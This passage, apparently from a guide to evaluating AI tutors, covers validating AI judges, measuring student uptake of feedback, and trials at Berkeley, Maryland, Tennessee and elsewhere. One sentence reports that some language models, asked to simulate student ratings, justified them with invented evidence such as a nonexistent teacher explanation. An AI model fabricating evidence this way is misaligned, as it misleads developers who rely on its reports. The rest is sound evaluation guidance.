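A tutor that always made the next step clear would score 70%, and one that never did would score 30%. Claude's 46.5% would correspond to a true share of about 41%, and Gemini's 63.5% to about 84%, so the gap between them would be about 43 points instead of 17.

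The gap could also be smaller than it looks, or even reversed, if FATE misjudges some chatbots more often than others. Other judges did this in the competition, where the teams' programs disagreed with the human ratings on 18% of replies from the language model Phi-3, 42% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, and 37% of those from expert human tutors.

The general pattern is still believable, because human raters also found that tutors were better at noticing mistakes than at making the next step clear. The ranking is much weaker evidence, and a school shouldn't choose Gemini over Claude because of it.

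### Checking a judge before using it

An evaluator who wants to use an AI judge can test it in a few days:

1. Collect about 100 replies from each tutor in the comparison, in the subject and age group that matter. Include replies to correct work, false replies and replies that give away the answer.
2. Ask at least two experienced teachers to rate them separately, using written definitions. With four tutors and a minute per reply, this takes each teacher about seven hours. If the teachers often disagree, improve the definitions and try again, because there is no clear standard yet for the judge to meet.
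3. Compare the judge's ratings with the teachers', separately for each dimension and each tutor. The judge should do clearly better than always giving the most common rating, and nearly as well as the teachers agree with each other.
4. Take some good replies and spoil each in one way, for example by changing a number, adding the final answer or replacing a precise question with a vague one. The judge should lower the rating that the change affects and leave the others roughly where they were.
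5. Run the judge more than once on the same replies, and repeat the whole test when its developer updates it. Don't use a model to judge its own replies.

Someone should also read the replies that were made worse on purpose, to check that they are worse. Petukhova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to make replies worse in particular ways, as training material for their own tutor. When they looked at the versions meant to be less clear, they found that many were paraphrases just as good as the originals.

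If the judge fails on one dimension, the evaluator can still use it for the others. A judge that reliably detects when a tutor gives away the answer could search thousands of conversations for that fault, while teachers rate the quality of guidance in a small sample.

### Do different students get different messages?

A system can diagnose two students equally well and still send them different kinds of message, as human teachers do. Hattie and Timperley cite research in which teachers gave weaker students more praise, and in which the little feedback those students received on self-regulation was usually negative. In an older study, teachers commented more often on lack of effort or poor behaviour in their feedback to boys, and on ability in their feedback to girls. Language models learn from text that people have written, so it makes sense to check whether their feedback shows similar patterns.

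Students can take extra praise as a judgment of their ability. Hattie and Timperley describe experiments in which older students who saw a teacher praise a student's success concluded that the teacher thought the student had little ability. Younger students took the praise as a compliment.

An evaluator can look for unequal messages by submitting the same 100 drafts twice and changing only what the prompt says about the writer. Someone who can't see the descriptions then sorts the comments by level. Suppose the tool comments on the argument in 70 drafts under one description and in 50 under the other, and makes up the difference with praise and spelling corrections. Each comment is accurate and polite, so a teacher reading them one at a time might approve of nearly all of them. The problem is visible only when someone compares the two sets.

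Some differences are reasonable. A student who is still learning English may need simpler wording, and Hattie and Timperley cite a finding that students from collectivist cultures preferred more indirect feedback. But adjusting a tool's tone to a student's name or nationality is guesswork. It would be better to base the tone on how the student writes or what tone they say they prefer.

### What the ratings leave out

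Maurya and colleagues' dimensions cover Black and Wiliam's five strategies very unevenly:

| Strategy | Dimensions that bear on it | What they miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarifying and sharing learning intentions and criteria for success | None directly | Whether the student knows what good work looks like, and whether the message refers to it |
| Engineering discussions and tasks that elicit evidence | Guidance and a clear next step, when the reply asks a question | Whether the student's answer would help the tutor to tell one difficulty from another |
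| Providing feedback that moves learners forward | Identifying and locating the mistake, guidance, a clear next step; also coherence and tone | Whether the message suits this student, and whether it is true |
| Activating students as instructional resources for one another | None | Whether the tutor ever encourages students to compare or discuss their work |
| Activating students as the owners of their own learning | Not giving away the answer | Whether the message helps students to check their own work, and whether the tutor gives less help as they improve |

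(The remaining dimension, sounding human, doesn't belong to any of the strategies.)

A short reply can't do everything in this table, and a tutor that mentioned the learning goal in every message would become tiresome. An evaluator should look for the missing strategies across a whole conversation, or several weeks of conversations. The competition's ratings can't be used for this, because each covers a single reply. They also apply only to mathematical mistakes in English-language conversations. Essays need different questions, because the weakness of an argument often can't be traced to a mistake in one place.

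Whether a message works also depends on things its text doesn't show, such as when it arrives and whether a score appears next to it. Hattie and Timperley describe an experiment in which delaying feedback made almost no difference on easy questions but improved results on difficult ones by 1.17 standard deviations, possibly because students had more time to think. The effect is suspiciously large for one experiment, but it suggests that an excellent hint can arrive too soon. Butler's experiments suggested that a score next to a comment may distract students from the advice.

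The most serious omission is that a rater who sees one reply can't tell whether it depended on the student's work. Suppose a tutor responds to every mistake in adding fractions with "You need a common denominator before you can add. What number do 2 and 3 both divide into?", changing only the numbers. For the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, this reply could earn full marks on all eight dimensions. But the tutor would have sent the same message to a student who found the common denominator correctly and then wrote 3 + 2 = 6. The tutor has not used the evidence in the student's work, so the message isn't formative by Black and Wiliam's definition, even if it happens to suit the first student.

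To find out whether a tutor responds to differences in students' work, the evaluator has to change the work and see whether the reply changes. For the fractions tutor, that means submitting four answers to the same question, one with a slip, one showing a misconception, one showing a gap in knowledge and one correct, then giving the replies to a teacher in random order. If the teacher can't match the replies to the answers, the tutor probably isn't responding to the differences between them.

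## Measuring whether students use the feedback

If a tutor diagnoses a mistake correctly and writes a good reply, but the student closes the window without reading it, that isn't formative assessment, because nobody has used the evidence. *The development of student feedback literacy* (Carless and Boud, 2018) defines feedback by whether students use it: "Information becomes feedback only when students act on it".

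A student can use a comment without following it. A student who reads "add an example" may reread the paragraph and rightly decide that it already has one. An evaluator should therefore measure uptake, meaning what students do with feedback in their next attempt or revision, but shouldn't expect students to follow every comment.

### Opening, understanding, acting and acting correctly

For a comment to improve a student's work, the student has to open it, understand it, act on it and get the change right. Jacobs, Haas and Kiesler (2025), in *Student Engagement with GenAI's Tutoring Feedback*, observed all four steps. Twenty students on a German programming course wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud while they solved Python problems. Each time they asked for help, a language model produced four pieces of feedback that they could open separately: a description of the mistake, an explanation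 with an example, a hint about the next step and a general strategy.

| Event | Pieces of feedback |
| --- | --- |
| The model produced it | 688 |
| The student opened it | 384 |
| The student read at least part of it | 380 |
| The student changed the code in response | 201 |
| The change brought the code closer to a solution, with no new errors | 160 |

Understanding is harder to count, but the students' spoken thoughts give some idea of it. Students showed understanding aloud for 79 pieces of feedback, for example by naming the change the code needed, and 71 of these led to an improvement. They merely agreed ("Ah, okay") with another 89, of which 59 did. An evaluator who asks "Did you understand the comment?" will mostly hear mere agreement, so it is better to ask students what they are going to change.

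Some of the inaction was sensible. Students said they already knew the content of 39 pieces of feedback, and they left their code unchanged after 36 of these. Leaving the code alone in those cases wasn't a failure to use the feedback, because the tool had wasted their time with things they already knew.

These students read nearly everything they opened, but they were wearing eye-tracking glasses and were paid €40, so students at home may well read less. Reading time can also mislead, because a log of page views can't distinguish confusion from interest. *That's Not the Feedback I Need!* (Jacobs, Kempf and Kiesler, 2025), an earlier study of 11 students, found that inexperienced programmers looked at AI feedback for twice as long as the others but couldn't always understand it.

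### Ten thousand submissions at Berkeley

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed attempt to measure the last two events. It covers 10,235 submissions to ten problems in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students could resubmit as often as they liked. After each failed submission, automatic tests showed them which cases their code had failed, and an AI tutor added a comment.

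The course used two tutors built on GPT-4, one in 2024 and one in 2025. The 2024 tutor received the problem, the student's code, the test results and earlier attempts, and wrote a comment. The 2025 tutor first picked likely misconceptions from a list the instructors had written, then wrote a comment addressing them. Both did well on Maurya and colleagues' eight rating dimensions. An AI judge found that the 2024 tutor identified the student's mistake in 94% of its comments and the 2025 tutor in 98%.

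The same judge, GPT-4.1, then compared each submission with the student's next one. For every sentence of the tutor's comment, it decided whether the sentence had influenced the student's changes and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. This gave two scores for each comment:

relevance score = sentences acted on / all sentences in the comment

success score = sentences applied correctly / sentences acted on

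Suppose a student is writing a program to count the even numbers from 1 to *n*, and the tutor's comment has five sentences:

| Sentence | What the student does | Acted on? | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the count to zero before the loop, not inside it. | Moves the line above the loop | Yes | Yes |
| Your loop stops before it reaches *n*. | Makes the loop run one number past *n* | Yes | No |
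| To test whether a number is even, look at the remainder when you divide it by 2. | Checks for a remainder of 1, which finds odd numbers | Yes | No |
| Add 1 to the count each time, not the number itself. | Adds 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Return the count only after the loop has finished. | Leaves the line where it was | No | – |

The relevance score is 4/5 = 0.8 and the success score is 2/4 = 0.5. Both scores are needed, because a student who had made only the first change would have a perfect success score of 1 but a relevance score of 0.2, with most of the program still wrong.

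The two scores separated the tutors more clearly than the ratings had:

| Assignment | Relevance, 2024 tutor | Relevance, 2025 tutor | Success, 2024 tutor | Success, 2025 tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67.3% | 82.5% | 26.3% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 32.6% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 82.4% | 49.0% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 86.3% | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 84.9% | 47.7% | 52.7% |

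Students acted on more of the second tutor's advice in every assignment. They also applied it correctly more often in the first two assignments. In the third and fifth, the difference could be due to chance, and in the fourth they did slightly worse. Naming a misconception may have been enough to get students to change the right part of their code, but not to help them solve the harder problems.

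Students had higher success scores when the tutor gave away the answer. With the 2024 tutor, the average was 67.8% for comments that revealed the answer and 50.9% for those that didn't. With the 2025 tutor, the averages were 79.4% and 53.0%, but that tutor revealed the answer in only 0.35% of its comments, so the 79.4% is based on about 25 comments at most. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students copied the answers. A developer who adjusted a tutor to raise its success score would therefore probably produce one that gives away answers. The simplest way to prevent this is to calculate the score only for comments that don't reveal the answer, and to report separately how many do.

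The comparison between the tutors also has weaknesses. The tutors served different students in different years, and the 2025 students may have had more practice with AI. Niousha and colleagues didn't test what students had learned. They also couldn't be sure that a comment caused a change, because the automatic tests had already shown students which cases failed. Two people checked the judge's decisions, but on only 20 interactions.

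Finally, the relevance and success scores barely predicted whether students found a comment helpful. Students rated about 38% of the comments. Niousha and colleagues used a pseudo-R², which is 0 when a set of measures doesn't improve predictions and higher when it does. It was 0.0047 for the relevance and success scores, 0.0048 for the ratings of the comments' quality, and 0.0064 for both together. They conclude that students' actions are more strongly associated with perceived helpfulness than the quality of the comment is. The individual relevance and success scores are more consistently associated with helpfulness than the individual quality ratings, but the two sets predict it about equally poorly.

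### Comments that half the students never saw

The Berkeley students received a comment whether or not they wanted one, but when students have to open the feedback themselves, many don't. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, studied a compulsory English course at a Japanese university, where 1,899 students submitted 20,255 drafts of short essays. After each draft, students could open a screen that highlighted and explained their language errors and suggested what to do about them.

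Almost half of the students (49.76%) never opened the grammar feedback. The software generated 144,790 comments, and students viewed 19,470 of them, or about 13%. Experts reviewing all the comments would mostly have assessed text that no student read.

Coyne and colleagues compared three ways of producing the comments. One filled in fixed templates, and the other two used a language model to write explanations. Four experienced teachers rated the template comments 3.14 out of 5 on average for overall quality, and the other two 4.51 and 4.36. Students rated all three similarly with the like and dislike buttons. Likes made up 90% of the ratings for the template comments, compared with 95% and 93% for the other two.

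The teachers' ratings of individual comments had no statistically significant link to the students' ratings. The teachers gave an average of 4.12 to comments that students had liked and 3.83 to those they had disliked. Coyne and colleagues take this to mean that teachers and students judge different things. That may be right, but the data are too limited to show it. Students left only 597 ratings, about 3% of the comments they viewed, and only about 45 were dislikes. With so few ratings and only moderate agreement among the teachers about overall quality, a real link could easily go undetected.

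### Do AI comments lead to better revisions?

The first experiments on revision used models that are now obsolete. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial by Meyer and colleagues in which some students revised an essay with comments from GPT-3.5, while others were just told to revise. The comments improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, but raised students' ratings of usefulness by 1.19. The second group was rating only a general instruction to revise, so their lower ratings aren't surprising, but anyone who saw only the ratings would have expected much better essays from the group that received comments.

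A more demanding test is whether AI improves on the comments students already get. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a University of Michigan economics course that randomly assigned 354 students to two groups. One group received comments that teaching assistants wrote on their own. The other received comments from assistants who could see AI suggestions and adopt, edit or reject them. The groups swapped conditions for the second essay.

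Average scores rose with both kinds of comment, from 50% to 67% with the assistants' own and from 47% to 69% with the AI-assisted ones. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the advantage of AI assistance at five percentage points, or 0.5 standard deviations. But the two groups did about equally well on a later test.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.5. First, the assistants wrote nearly twice as much with AI suggestions (286 words per essay instead of 157), so students may have benefited from more comments rather than better ones. Second, GPT-4o scored the essays using the same rubric and much the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. Suppose the program overlooks a student's explanation of who pays a tax and suggests adding one. The student adds a redundant sentence, the program detects it this time, and the score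 goes up. Lu and colleagues had an expert check 2,100 of the scorer's decisions, and 84.6% were correct. That is reasonably accurate, but the check doesn't show whether the mistakes favoured the AI-assisted group.

A comparison group is essential, because students often improve a draft without help. *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026) reports on AI writing feedback that teachers reviewed before 10,195 school students received it. A language model scored the drafts 80.74 on average before revision and 85.75 afterwards. That five-point gain includes any improvements the students would have made just by rereading their work.

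The tool may also have written part of the revision. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to revise a text with different kinds of AI help. A version that explained its scores against a rubric led to the biggest improvement, as scored by a language model, and people rated it the most helpful. But the interface could also suggest rewritten passages, which users accepted with a click. A teacher deciding what a student needs to practise has to know which of the new sentences the student wrote.

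### Can language models stand in for students?

Studies with real students are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of the student. In *FeedEval* (2026), a small model revised 300 essays using good and poor comments, and experts preferred the versions based on good comments 70.3% of the time. This kind of test is an inexpensive way to check whether a comment contains instructions that somebody could follow. It can't show whether a 14-year-old would open the comment, understand it or act on it, because the model follows the instructions it is given.

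Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, tested whether six models could predict how students rate feedback. They used 4,478 evaluations in which 321 Japanese high-school students judged AI comments on biology questions. There were six kinds of comment, including encouraging, comprehensive and keyword-focused ones.

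Some models could roughly predict students' average ratings. Without any information about the students, GPT-5's average ratings for the different kinds of comment had a correlation of 0.64 with the students' averages, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The smallest model's correlation was only 0.06. For individual students, the correlations were mostly around 0.1. They rose when the models were given six of a student's earlier ratings, but only to 0.48 at best.

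The models overrated long, comprehensive comments. When GPT-5's average rating differed from the students' by at least one point on the three-point scale, GPT-5's was always higher, and nearly half of these cases involved comprehensive comments. A developer who used such a model to choose between drafts of a tutor would probably choose a long-winded one. Some models' justifications for their ratings also included invented evidence, such as that a comment was consistent with a teacher's explanation that didn't exist.

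Even a perfect simulation of these ratings would be of limited use, since students' ratings are themselves a poor guide to what students do.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it records | How it misleads | A useful check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | Whether students opened the feedback | Students can open a comment without reading it, or spend a long time on it because they are lost | Ask some students what they will change, and why |
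| Ratings | What students who chose to respond thought of it | Few respond, and they may like comments they never use | Look at what the same students did next |
| Revisions | Whether the work changed and got better | Students may have made the change anyway, or accepted the tool's own wording | Hide some comments at random, and have people score the results |
| Next attempts | Whether students got the next try right | On the same problem, they can copy a revealed answer | Set a new problem of the same kind, with the feedback hidden |

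Ratings are the easiest of these to collect and probably the easiest to misuse. Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025), in *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores*, asked physics students at Purdue University about AI comments on their quiz explanations. Most students called the comments "mostly useful", although they arrived a week or more after the quiz, too late to improve the answer. Ratings can also change as the novelty wears off. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, collected 2,988 appraisals from 283 Estonian students. Students called the feedback unhelpful in about a tenth of the appraisals, and did so more often towards the end of the semester, which a survey in the second week would have missed.

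Revisions are better evidence if the evaluator can work out which changes students would have made anyway. One way is to hide a comment from a random half of the students who would otherwise get it. Then

uptake due to the comment = share who make the change after seeing it − share who make it without seeing it

Suppose a tool would advise 200 students to answer an objection in their essays, and the evaluator hides this advice from 100 of them. Of the students who see it, 45 add an answer, but so do 30 of those who don't. The evaluator would measure an uptake of 45% from a log of the first group alone, but the advice caused only 15 percentage points of that. The evaluator can show the other students the advice after they hand in their revisions.

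### Teaching students to use feedback

If students ignore good comments, the developer could improve the tool, but Carless and Boud would also look at whether the students have learned to use feedback. They argue that students need "feedback literacy", which includes appreciating what feedback is for, judging the quality of work, managing their feelings about criticism and taking action. They see low feedback literacy as one of the main barriers to effective feedback, and one that writing more comments won't remove. They also hold teachers responsible, since students can't act on comments that arrive after the last assignment.

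Carless and Boud recommend two activities. In one, students comment on one another's drafts, which gives them practice at applying criteria and finding problems. In the other, they compare several samples of work and discuss with the teacher what makes some better than others. A student who has done this is more likely to understand a comment such as "develop your counterargument". Both activities need coaching. Carless and Boud describe a study in which a teacher demonstrated good comments on a sample essay and then coached students on their own comments. The students' comments became more specific, and the writers used them. Carless and Boud support their argument with examples but do not test a whole programme.

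Software can also be designed to encourage some of these habits. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, compared three versions of a platform on which 13,037 university students wrote questions and notes for their classmates to study:

| Version | Semester | Items that students edited after using the AI feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI comments that students could read | First half of 2025 | 18.8% |
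| An optional AI chat, with no comments | Second half of 2025 | 0.2% |
| AI comments, then a prompt to select suggestions and discuss them with the AI | First half of 2026 | 28.9% |

The optional chat failed. Students wrote 15,548 items with it available and edited only 32 of them after asking it for help. A school that adds a chatbot to its website and waits for students to use it might see a similar result.

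The advantage of the third version over the first is less certain. The third version ran on a newer model, and Alsaiari and colleagues measured its uptake more generously. They counted any edit made after its comments, but for the first version they counted only edits made immediately after the comments. Classmates marked the work of students who had the third version 0.14 points out of 5 higher than that of students who had the first. But they also marked the work of students who had the chat version 0.05 points higher, even though hardly anyone had used the chat, so some of the 0.14 may reflect differences between the students in each semester.

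Students who are prompted to choose among suggestions also may not learn to choose well. Karjus and colleagues think the benefits of AI feedback depend on whether students learn to use it selectively, and students may need to reject a lot of it. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students who didn't know where comments came from rejected more than 40% of the AI's and less than 20% of their instructors'. To find out whether students have learned to choose, an evaluator could turn off the prompts after a few weeks and give the class ten suggestions on a sample essay, three of them wrong. Students who accepted all ten would have a perfect uptake rate without having learned to judge feedback.

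## Testing whether students learn

Students can act on good advice, fix every mistake and still be unable to solve the next problem alone. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of both practice and learning in nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who had an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 got grades 48% higher on practice problems than students without it, so an evaluator who looked only at practice would have recommended the tool. Once the researchers took GPT-4 away, however, the same students got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it.

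### What a trial needs

Random assignment matters because students who choose to use a tool usually differ from those who don't. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor, in an Arizona district with 6,000 middle-school students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit organisation that commissioned the study, equated this with about three extra months of learning. But nobody assigned the students at random, and Barshay points out that the regular users may have been more motivated to practise.

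The evaluator also has to say what the comparison group will do instead. Suppose students average 70 marks after ordinary homework, 74 after using practice software, and 75 after using the same software with an AI tutor. A trial comparing the full product with homework would show a gain of five marks, which is the right figure for a school choosing between the two. The evaluator would have to compare the product with the same software without the tutor to find that the AI added only one of those marks.

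Students should take the final test without the tool, preferably some time after using it, because doing well in practice doesn't prove that they have learned. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, some of whom had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Without AI help, this rule raised the share of students who managed such a streak by almost 29 percentage points, but it made no clear difference to their results on a test about a week later.

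The analysis should include everyone assigned to the tool, even students who never logged in. Otherwise, a tool that has no effect can appear to work. For example, the 50 most motivated of 100 students given such a tool might use it and average 78 on the final test, while the other 50 average 66. If a comparison group with the same mix of students averages 72, comparing only the users with that group would show a gain of six marks. Across all 100 students, the average is 72, the same as the comparison group's.

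Leaving students out can also hide a benefit. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the practice website Khan Academy, in remedial mathematics sessions that students left once their scores had improved enough. If the tutor worked, the students it helped most would tend to leave first, and it would look ineffective among those who remained. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept every student in the analysis after the first term of remedial sessions. By the last term, about 40% of the students in the analysis had left the sessions. The estimated effect was almost the same without them. However, leaving them out would have made the comparison unfair, because the Khanmigo students still in the sessions tended to begin the term with lower scores than the comparison students still in the sessions.

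### How many students

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, researchers who assign students individually need about

15.7 / 0.2² = 392 students in each group

(This is the earlier sample-size formula, with 15.7 in place of the rounded 16.)

Often they have to assign whole classes, because a teacher can't easily plan a lesson around a tool that only half the class has. Because classmates tend to get similar results, the twenty-fifth student in a class adds less information than the first. If each class has 25 students, and 10% of the variation in results lies between classes, researchers have to multiply the number of students by

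1 + (25 − 1) × 0.10 = 3.4

That makes 392 × 3.4 ≈ 1,333 students, or 54 classes, in each group. Larger classes would reduce the number of classes only slightly. With 50 students per class, each group would need 47 classes and about 2,313 students.

Earlier test scores help much more. Oreopoulos and Low had only 53 groups to assign, each consisting of the students in one grade at one school. Without earlier scores, the standard error of their estimate, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, was 0.046 standard deviations. Adjusting for each student's score at the start of the term cut the standard error to 0.019. They would have needed nearly six times as many groups to get the same precision without those scores.

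### Practice that didn't turn into learning

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial by Bastani and colleagues took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11. Four 90-minute sessions covered around 15% of the term's mathematics. The comparison group practised with textbooks and class notes.

The trial tested two versions of GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" had extra instructions meant to protect learning. Students with GPT Tutor improved their practice grades by 127%, far more than students with GPT Base, and mostly avoided the later loss that those students had. But according to Oreopoulos and colleagues, they showed no clear gain over students without AI. Practice grades therefore did not show which version harmed learning, or whether either one improved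 it.

Bastani and colleagues think students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch". The tutor that replied "*x* is 5" to a student stuck on 3*x* + 5 = 20 gave the same kind of crutch. Newer, better models than GPT-4 won't necessarily solve this problem, since students can copy a correct answer as easily as a wrong one.

### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland tested its own AI study assistant before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports on a trial with 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. Liu, Sweet and colleagues sorted 30 instructors into groups that taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors would have the assistant. It ran on GPT-4o and used course materials the instructor had selected.

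Among sections of the same course, students with access to the AI tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Their recorded participation on the course website (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) was 0.90 standard deviations lower. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, the first version of the paper, appeared in October 2026, and its abstract gave only the 0.37 estimate for grades. The later version's abstract adds the estimate for all courses, a drop of 0.29 standard deviations that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The later title also refers to the effects of "access" to a tutor instead of "AI tutoring".

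The new title is more accurate, because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and around 40% of those had just one session. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Bartanen argues that such large effects aren't believable when so few people used the tool. Some arithmetic supports this. If the whole loss came from students who used the assistant, and 15% of students in the same-course comparison did so, then

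effect on each user = −0.37 / 0.15 ≈ −2.5 standard deviations

A loss of that size would drop an average student below 99 out of 100 classmates. A chatbot is unlikely to have caused this in students who had mostly asked it a few questions.

If the tool's users didn't produce the difference, chance may well have. Instructors set their own grades, some more strictly than others, and each group had only 15 instructors, with about 79 students each. If differences between instructors accounted for 10% of the variation in grades, the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 students assigned individually. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.34 standard deviations or more, though matching instructors by course should allow it to detect somewhat smaller ones. Chance could also explain the lower participation, because instructors differ in how many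 quizzes and discussions they put online. The researchers could check by comparing the same instructors' grades and course websites in earlier terms.

The assistant may also have affected students who never opened it. For example, instructors might have answered fewer questions or set fewer activities because they expected the assistant to help. Liu and colleagues found that students who used it were more likely than classmates who didn't to report asking their instructors fewer questions. But these students had chosen to use it, so the comparison has the same weakness as the Goblins study.

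The trial provides no evidence that access to the assistant helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. The university seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) reports that the university is holding off on a wider release and quotes its provost, Jennifer King Rice: "We don't have clear findings from the study." Palmer also notes that students had access to other AI tools, so the comparison group may have used AI too.

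The results of the Maryland and Goblins studies, both of which Jing Liu worked on, don't contradict each other, although Barshay calls them "opposite". The Goblins study compared keen users with everyone else, which tends to make a tool look better than it is. The Maryland trial compared everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't.

### Two trials in Tennessee

Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4, and set it up to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. The Khanmigo trial ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial sessions. The other grades carried on as usual, and in 14 of the schools this included using other practice software without a conversational AI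 tutor.

The programme raised scores on the district's mathematics test by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, but the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. For students who stayed in the sessions throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of about 0.14. The programme costs around $15 per student per year, so even a small gain may be worth the money.

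Khanmigo itself probably had little to do with the gain. Nearly all the students (96%) tried it at least once, but when they made mistakes in an exercise session, the median student sent it a message only 17% of the time. Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages from the second year:

| What students sent | Share of messages |
| --- | --- |
| A number or short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
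| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply ("idk") or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret, because "48" is a complete answer when the tutor asks "What is 6 times 8?" Even so, most students said little to Khanmigo about their own thinking. The amount they practised did change. They spent about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, and their gain per hour was similar to that found in other research on Khan Academy without AI. A school that bought the programme would have good reason to be satisfied. But in Bennett's terms, the efficacy argument for the tutor would fail, because the improvement didn't come from the tutor's use of evidence.

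The trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, in the same district, isolates the effect of the AI much better. They built a practice platform called NUMI and randomly assigned individual students to use it with or without an AI tutor. Both groups had the same videos and exercises. After a mistake, students without the tutor saw a worked solution, while those with it could go through the problem step by step. They also randomised which students had to get three answers in a row right and which of two topics each student practised.

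The AI made students with the three-in-a-row rule 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on their next attempt after a mistake. With it, they needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer to get there. On the test a week later, 40.2% of the AI group correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of the group without AI. This difference, between 0.06 and 0.07 standard deviations, is only marginally significant (p = 0.065).

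The two groups did about equally well on the matching question about the topic they hadn't practised, which makes it less likely that the AI group did better because it had stronger test-takers. The gain is small, but it came from one lesson of about 50 minutes and was nearly as large as the benefit of practising that exercise at all. A longer trial would be needed to show whether such gains add up or fade.

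### Trials with better results

Google's LearnLM Team and the British mathematics platform Eedi compared AI with human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial covered seven weeks of lessons with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. They randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint after a mistake and 74 to get a conversation with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each conversation to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. Human tutors checked every message from LearnLM before students saw it.

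| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row is the best evidence of learning, because students answered a new question on a new topic before getting any help with it. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranges from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. LearnLM's advantage over the hints is more certain. The hints were also formative in Black and Wiliam's sense, because they depended on which wrong answer the student had chosen, but students still did better after a conversation.

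This is a strong result for a supervised tutor over a short period. Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged, but what they did with the rest could have affected the result. Eedi also told LearnLM which misconception lay behind the student's answer, so the trial didn't test whether LearnLM could work that out alone. Because the same student could have a human tutor for one mistake and LearnLM for the next, the trial can't show how a term with LearnLM would affect learning. Its designers recommend a longer trial in which each student keeps one kind of support and takes an external test.

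Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor against good teaching rather than ordinary practice. As Oreopoulos and Low describe it, Harvard undergraduates took two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. On a test immediately afterwards, students had learned roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, which is impressive against such a strong alternative. However, the trial compared whole lessons, so better explanations or the freedom to work at one's own pace might account for some of the difference. The immediate test also didn't measure how much students remembered a month later.

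Another positive result comes from Ghana, where Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that students used through WhatsApp twice a week at school. Oreopoulos and Low report a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations across eleven schools. The sessions supplemented other teaching, so extra time on mathematics may explain part of the gain.

### Comparisons with human feedback and pooled results

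A comparison of AI and human feedback works best when only the source of the feedback differs. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) came close to this in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*. They randomly assigned 274 participants working on algebra or statistics to get help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only ChatGPT's help led to significantly larger gains than no help.

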